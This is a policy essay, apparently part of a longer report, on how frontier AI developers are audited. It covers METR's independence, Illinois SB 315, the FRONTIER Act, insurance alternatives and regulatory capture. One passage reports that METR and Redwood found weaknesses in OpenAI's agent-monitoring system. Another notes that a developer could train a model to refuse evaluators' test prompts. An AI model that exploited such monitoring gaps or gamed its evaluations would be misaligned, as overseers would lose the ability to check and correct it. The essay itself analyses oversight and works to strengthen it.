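METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had both worked at OpenAI. One member of the METR team that studied Anthropic's acceleration had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Patent examiners favoured firms they might later join, so a declined offer doesn't entirely remove the concern. Still, disclosure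 and review are sensible responses in a field with so few qualified people.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic. They point out that both have ties to the AI safety movement. METR says it takes no funding from the large AI companies, though it acknowledges that it gets free access to models.

This criticism concerns a different bias from the one people worry about in auditors paid by their clients. Reviewers who share Anthropic's view that AI is dangerous might overstate the danger, or trust Anthropic more than its rivals because it talks about risk in familiar terms. METR's criticisms of Anthropic in May and November don't settle whether METR has this bias, because a reviewer inclined to worry about AI would also fault the company for weak evidence of safety and for understating the speed of progress. A finding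 by METR that Anthropic had exaggerated a risk would be stronger evidence of independence.

Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies can still have financial ties to them. Their donors may own shares in a developer. A stock market listing would make many of Anthropic's employees and early investors rich, and some of them may want to support AI safety. The US nuclear regulator restricts its inspectors' shares in nuclear firms, and evaluators could take a similar precaution by publishing their large donors' holdings in the companies they assess.

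### What a backcheck would have to compare

No one has rechecked the work of AI evaluators as researchers did with Gujarat's pollution auditors. When METR agrees with a company that a risk is low, the risk may be low, or METR may have been too trusting. Its published criticisms show that it will report some unwelcome findings, but nobody can tell how many it has left out.

The admissions in these reports are also a poor basis for comparing evaluators. METR appears compromised partly because it discloses its compromises, and an evaluator that made more of them but disclosed none would appear less compromised. The report on the four-company pilot has a similar gap, since it would look the same if a fifth company had joined and then silently withdrawn.

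A second evaluator could check the first by reading the same unredacted material and writing its own conclusions before seeing the original report. It could also compare the private report an evaluator gives the company with the public version, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. The second evaluator would need to get access from someone other than the company, or it would face the same pressure as the first.

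In October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems. METR has not verified this, but another team could test the patches in a few days. The Hugging Face investigation would be harder to repeat. A second team could reread the transcripts if OpenAI kept them, but it could test the model that most of the agents ran on only if OpenAI restored access to it.

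## Laws and proposals for auditing AI developers

An evaluator with a legal right to see a developer's files wouldn't have to stay on good terms with the developer to keep that access. Illinois has created such a right, a bill in Congress would create a stronger one, and Connecticut will soon test a voluntary scheme. In all three, the developer still picks its own auditor.

### What the laws and bills provide

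Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From January 2028, a developer must hire a third-party auditor every year if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, chiefly whether it has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The developer writes the framework itself, so it could pass the audit by following a weak one.

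The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the auditor can still hope to win the developer's next contract, and the same incentive distorted credit ratings.

Auditors may see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require them to read on its premises and forbid copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes the report with its own redactions, which it must describe and justify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a bad finding therefore has no clear power to check. The drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, though, because the Act exempts any in its possession from freedom-of-information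 requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support doesn't show that they shaped it, since safety rules can suit both the public and the industry. Still, it is fairly easy for a company to support a law that lets it choose its auditor and redact the report.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require a compliance audit much like the Illinois one. It would set stricter rules for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

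At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, describing any limits on its access. METR changed the emphasis and tone of its OpenAI report after the company commented on a draft. Simultaneous delivery would make such changes harder, at least formally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could read the full text and decide whether a redaction went too far. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

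Without such an emergency, a bad report might have little consequence for the developer. This part of the bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failures such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or not responding to its findings. A developer that responded on time but changed very little would not violate any of these duties, unless the Under Secretary's future rules required corrective action.

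IVOs would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary to attract any applicants, because few nonprofits could survive a billion-dollar claim. But this immunity removes nearly all the liability from the shading inequality, so the main deterrent for IVOs would be the loss of their licence or reputation.

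The rule on losing a licence is better designed. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. The exception rewards candour, but it also gives an IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness, to make sure it has named any that later comes to light.

The bill went to committee on 23 July and was still there in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it passes, the Illinois audits may never happen, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the state laws the bill is meant to override.

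Connecticut's pilot would probably survive, since it imposes no requirements on developers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state approve up to five IVOs from October 2027 until March 2031. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets. A company that passes can show its certificate in court if someone sues it over an injury or damaged property, but not if the attorney general brings the case. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and fifteen months is a short time to learn whether certified models cause less harm.

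California's SB 813 would have given developers a larger reward, a shield from liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that such a shield gives a company a reason to do only what earns the shield, whereas the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to prevent harm in any way that works. The bill failed in this year's session.

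The EU's AI Act puts duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree to use qualified outside evaluators unless they search and find none, or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties with fines.

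The White House accord of September 2026 relies on pledges. A month before the signing, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had reviewed a framework for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and planned to keep the text private.

| Text and status | Who chooses? | Who pays? | What may the auditor see? | Who publishes? | Who checks the auditor? |
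|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | All it reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | Developer, with redactions | No one named in the audit rules |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO tier: bill in committee | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Not fixed; probably the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Developer, with redactions that an official can review | Under Secretary, who can order repeat assessments |
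| Connecticut pilot: law, starts October 2027 | Developer, among up to five IVOs | Not fixed; probably the developer | Left to each IVO's procedures | IVO reports yearly to the state | Consumer protection department |
| California SB 813: failed | Developer | Probably the developer | Left to the private body | Left largely to the private body | Attorney general, through accreditation |
| EU code of practice: voluntary, in operation | Developer | Not fixed | Enough to test the model properly | Developer, in summary; the Commission receives more | The Commission, which can run its own tests |
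| White House accord: signed, voluntary | Developer | Varies | Whatever the two sides agree | Still under negotiation in October | No repeat checks so far |

The Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for AI. Two voluntary documents have begun to set some. One comes from AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding paper, "Frontier AI Auditing", defined four levels of assurance and argued that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. The levels run from a brief audit of one system to continuous checking that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. The other document, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness. The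 law doesn't require Illinois auditors to adopt these standards, but if they did, a developer could no longer hire whichever auditor asked for the least.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Only one AI audit mandate has a record to examine. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from screening candidates with automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, who divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer has to post a summary of the results, including these ratios, but doesn't have to improve them.

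New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to publish summaries of bias audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18. The law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no summary online is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

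The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints and received two in two years. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

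The comptroller's second look in effect checked the regulator's work. The gap it found doesn't establish capture, because nothing suggests that employers influenced the department, and a shortage of expertise would explain it at least as well. Illinois should avoid part of the problem because its thresholds are numerical and apply to a handful of famous companies that can't easily claim to be exempt. But a state office that lacks the expertise to question an audit report could file it without scrutiny, much as New York's department waited passively for complaints.

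### The argument over private verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic. In their scheme, government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. Competition among these regulators should lead to better methods than an agency could write into rules in advance. Anthropic would be a customer in such a market, which is a reason to examine the details but doesn't make the argument wrong.

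*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification that would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation and backed SB 813. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that private verifiers could separate the technical facts about an AI model from the political choice of how to respond to them.

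In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl doubts that anyone can separate technical questions from political ones, noting that vaccines are politically contested even though they are safe. Scholl's main objection is that the credit rating agencies also had government certification, yet they still competed to please the banks. Penalties for a bad audit are often small. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. Governments hesitate to destroy a large accounting firm because so few would be left.

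Scholl thinks randomly assigning clients to IVOs, the obvious remedy, would defeat the purpose of the scheme, because IVOs that don't have to compete for clients have no commercial reason to improve their methods.

This is a dilemma only if IVOs must compete for developers' favour. They could compete for the regulator's favour instead, for example if the regulator gave more assignments to those whose findings held up when rechecked. Fathom has also given up part of the position that Scholl attacks. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the nonprofit favours compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and a voluntary system for other harms, and accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. If so, assigning IVOs by lottery would have little downside for catastrophic risks, where a lenient verifier would do the most harm.

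Weil argues that a government with enough expertise to notice when an IVO is too lenient could have evaluated the models itself. This is partly right, but checking a sample takes far fewer people than doing all the work. In Gujarat, a few engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings. The US government also has some expertise already. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Those tests depend on voluntary agreements with the developers, so the centre would need its own right of access to check anyone's work without a developer's consent.

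### Making insurers the auditors

Weil would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. Like the boiler insurers, an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to examine the developer closely and insist on repairs. It could hire the same specialists that an IVO would. The government would only have to set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers could pay.

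Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that the company began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. It has stayed reliable because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a strict test. A rogue AI model, however, could attack a company that had never bought anything from its developer. The garages in New York had the same problem, because exhaust fumes also harm people other than the customer.

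A policy limit weakens an insurer's incentive to demand safeguards against damage far above that limit. In a hypothetical case, a policy pays at most $1 billion. One fault has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, which costs the insurer an average of $2 million a year. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which costs society an average of $100 million a year but the insurer only $100,000. Society would benefit greatly from a $1 million-a-year safeguard against the second fault, but the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

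Weil accepts this and proposes several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss. Weil also argues that many precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Containing a model during testing and protecting it from theft are examples. But finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon prevents few ordinary claims, so an insurer might well leave that test out.

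CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers writing AI exclusions into their policies. It attributes this to a lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and recommends a national incident database and a staged federal backstop for catastrophes. It also recommends that governments license IVOs, as a complement to insurance. Weil answers that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of past losses to base prices on, and that some already cover chatbot errors. But those losses are separate from one another, while a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

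Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. In an article from LawAI, a legal research institute where Weil is a fellow, an employee of an AI insurer asks whether AI insurers will spread good practice or merely protect their clients "with legal maneuvering". The employee has an interest in a favourable answer. An insurer that expects lawsuits might even prefer that a developer not write down its doubts, and investigators later relied on such written doubts at Boeing and Andersen.

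Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the risks that private companies can't. Developers above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based mainly on its computing power, and part of the money would fund safety research. The fee would be hard to manipulate because computing power is easier to measure than danger. But a careful developer and a careless one would pay about the same for similar training runs. Adjusting the fee more closely to risk would require an official's judgement, and developers would have a lot of money at stake in that decision.

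### Who would influence the licensing office

Research on industry influence over AI policy mostly concerns how rules are written. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy, and nine described companies controlling what officials know. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status, the deference that Kwak saw in bank regulators. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has coded 249 cases of industry influence on AI regulation. These interviews and case counts show what forms influence takes, but not how often it changed a decision. Neither study could cover an office that licenses AI auditors, because none was operating.

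Under the FRONTIER Act, pressure on such an office would be most effective in decisions about licensing and size thresholds. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on work. If no applicant ever qualified, the duty would never begin, so a developer would gain from every delay in licensing without having to win an argument about safety. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the size thresholds that decide which companies the Act covers, so a sympathetic official could release a company from its duties.

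The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the definition of the post sets no fixed term. A president who wanted gentler oversight could probably get it by replacing one person, as happened more openly at the board that inspects accountants.

Revoking a licence would be difficult even for a determined official. Suppose three IVOs serve five developers and one IVO proves lenient. If the Under Secretary revokes its licence, up to two developers will have no IVO until the other two IVOs can take them on, and those IVOs may lack the staff. The official would face the problem that Scholl describes in accounting, and both the developers and the lenient IVO would ask for leniency. An official who expected to work for any of them later would have another reason to agree.

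The bill does include one outside check. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. The report would be more useful if it also covered how the licensing office treated IVOs.

Secret rules would make regulatory capture harder to detect. If only the government and a few companies can read the White House framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have applied it evenly. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who fear that the largest companies will gain a head start. Stigler described this danger, in which established firms use regulation against newcomers, and it could exist alongside lax enforcement. Trahan told Nolan's publication, Fortune, that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it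 can be seen and questioned".

### Moving Gujarat's four changes to AI

Gujarat's experiment, which cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, combined payment from a central pool, random assignment, backchecks and accuracy pay.

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a registration fee to cover administrative costs, and Congress could raise it to pay for assessments too. The pool could also pay for the computing that developers now give evaluators for free. But it wouldn't give evaluators more time. SecureBio had four days to test a model for which AEF-1 would often suggest at least twenty, and a higher fee would not have delayed the release. A law would have to set a minimum testing period, which developers would oppose more strongly than a higher fee.

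There are too few evaluators to assign them easily by lottery, a problem Gujarat didn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. If that rule applied to whole organisations, and there were five large developers and four qualified evaluators, one developer would have no evaluator. Conflicts of interest would reduce the choice further, perhaps leaving only one name in the lottery. The EU code has an exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, which makes the shortage an advantage to them.

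A lottery could eventually relieve the shortage. Unlike New York's newest garages, a new evaluator with a guaranteed share of assignments wouldn't need to be lenient to get started. The FRONTIER Act would also let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, so the lottery could pick a general assessor that would hire experts in biology or computer security. But those experts are scarce too, and the assessor might choose agreeable ones.

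Backchecks make confidential information harder to protect, because a second evaluator needs the same access as the first, and each extra person with access could leak it. If the developer sees the questions in the first test, it can also train the model to refuse them, and the repeat test then measures a different model. MINT Research reports that Google DeepMind has piloted a method that hides the evaluator's test prompts from the company. With this method, a second evaluator could reuse the first one's test, provided the developer also kept an unaltered copy of the model.

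There is also no agreed measurement to repeat. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. One evaluator makes 50 attempts and sees two successes, and another makes 50 and sees eight. Honest evaluators could get both results by chance, since two or fewer successes would occur about one time in nine, and eight or more about one time in eight. With 500 attempts each, chance could not plausibly explain rates of 4% and 16%, but the difference could still arise because one evaluator gave the model better tools or clearer instructions. Gujarat's researchers dealt with noisy readings by averaging over many plants, but there are too few frontier developers to do the same.

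A second auditor could more easily recheck simpler facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests that its framework promised, whether a redaction hides what its description claims, or whether a patch was installed before release. The Illinois audits mostly cover these questions. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would provide the legal basis for a backcheck. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it, and the developer could see the order coming if officials used the power only after something had gone wrong. Having a different team repeat a fixed share of assessments, chosen at random, would fix both problems.

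Accuracy pay is the hardest part to apply to AI, because it requires a reliable answer to check reports against. If evaluators earned more when they agreed with a second evaluator, each would have an incentive to predict the other's report, and two people with the same training and friends could do that without examining the model closely. The regulator could instead compare reports with what happened later. For example, an evaluator who reported that a model couldn't find serious software flaws would lose pay if outsiders got it to do so within six months. But this would penalize only evaluators who understated the danger. Nobody can prove that a model will never do something, so an evaluator who exaggerated every danger would keep full pay.
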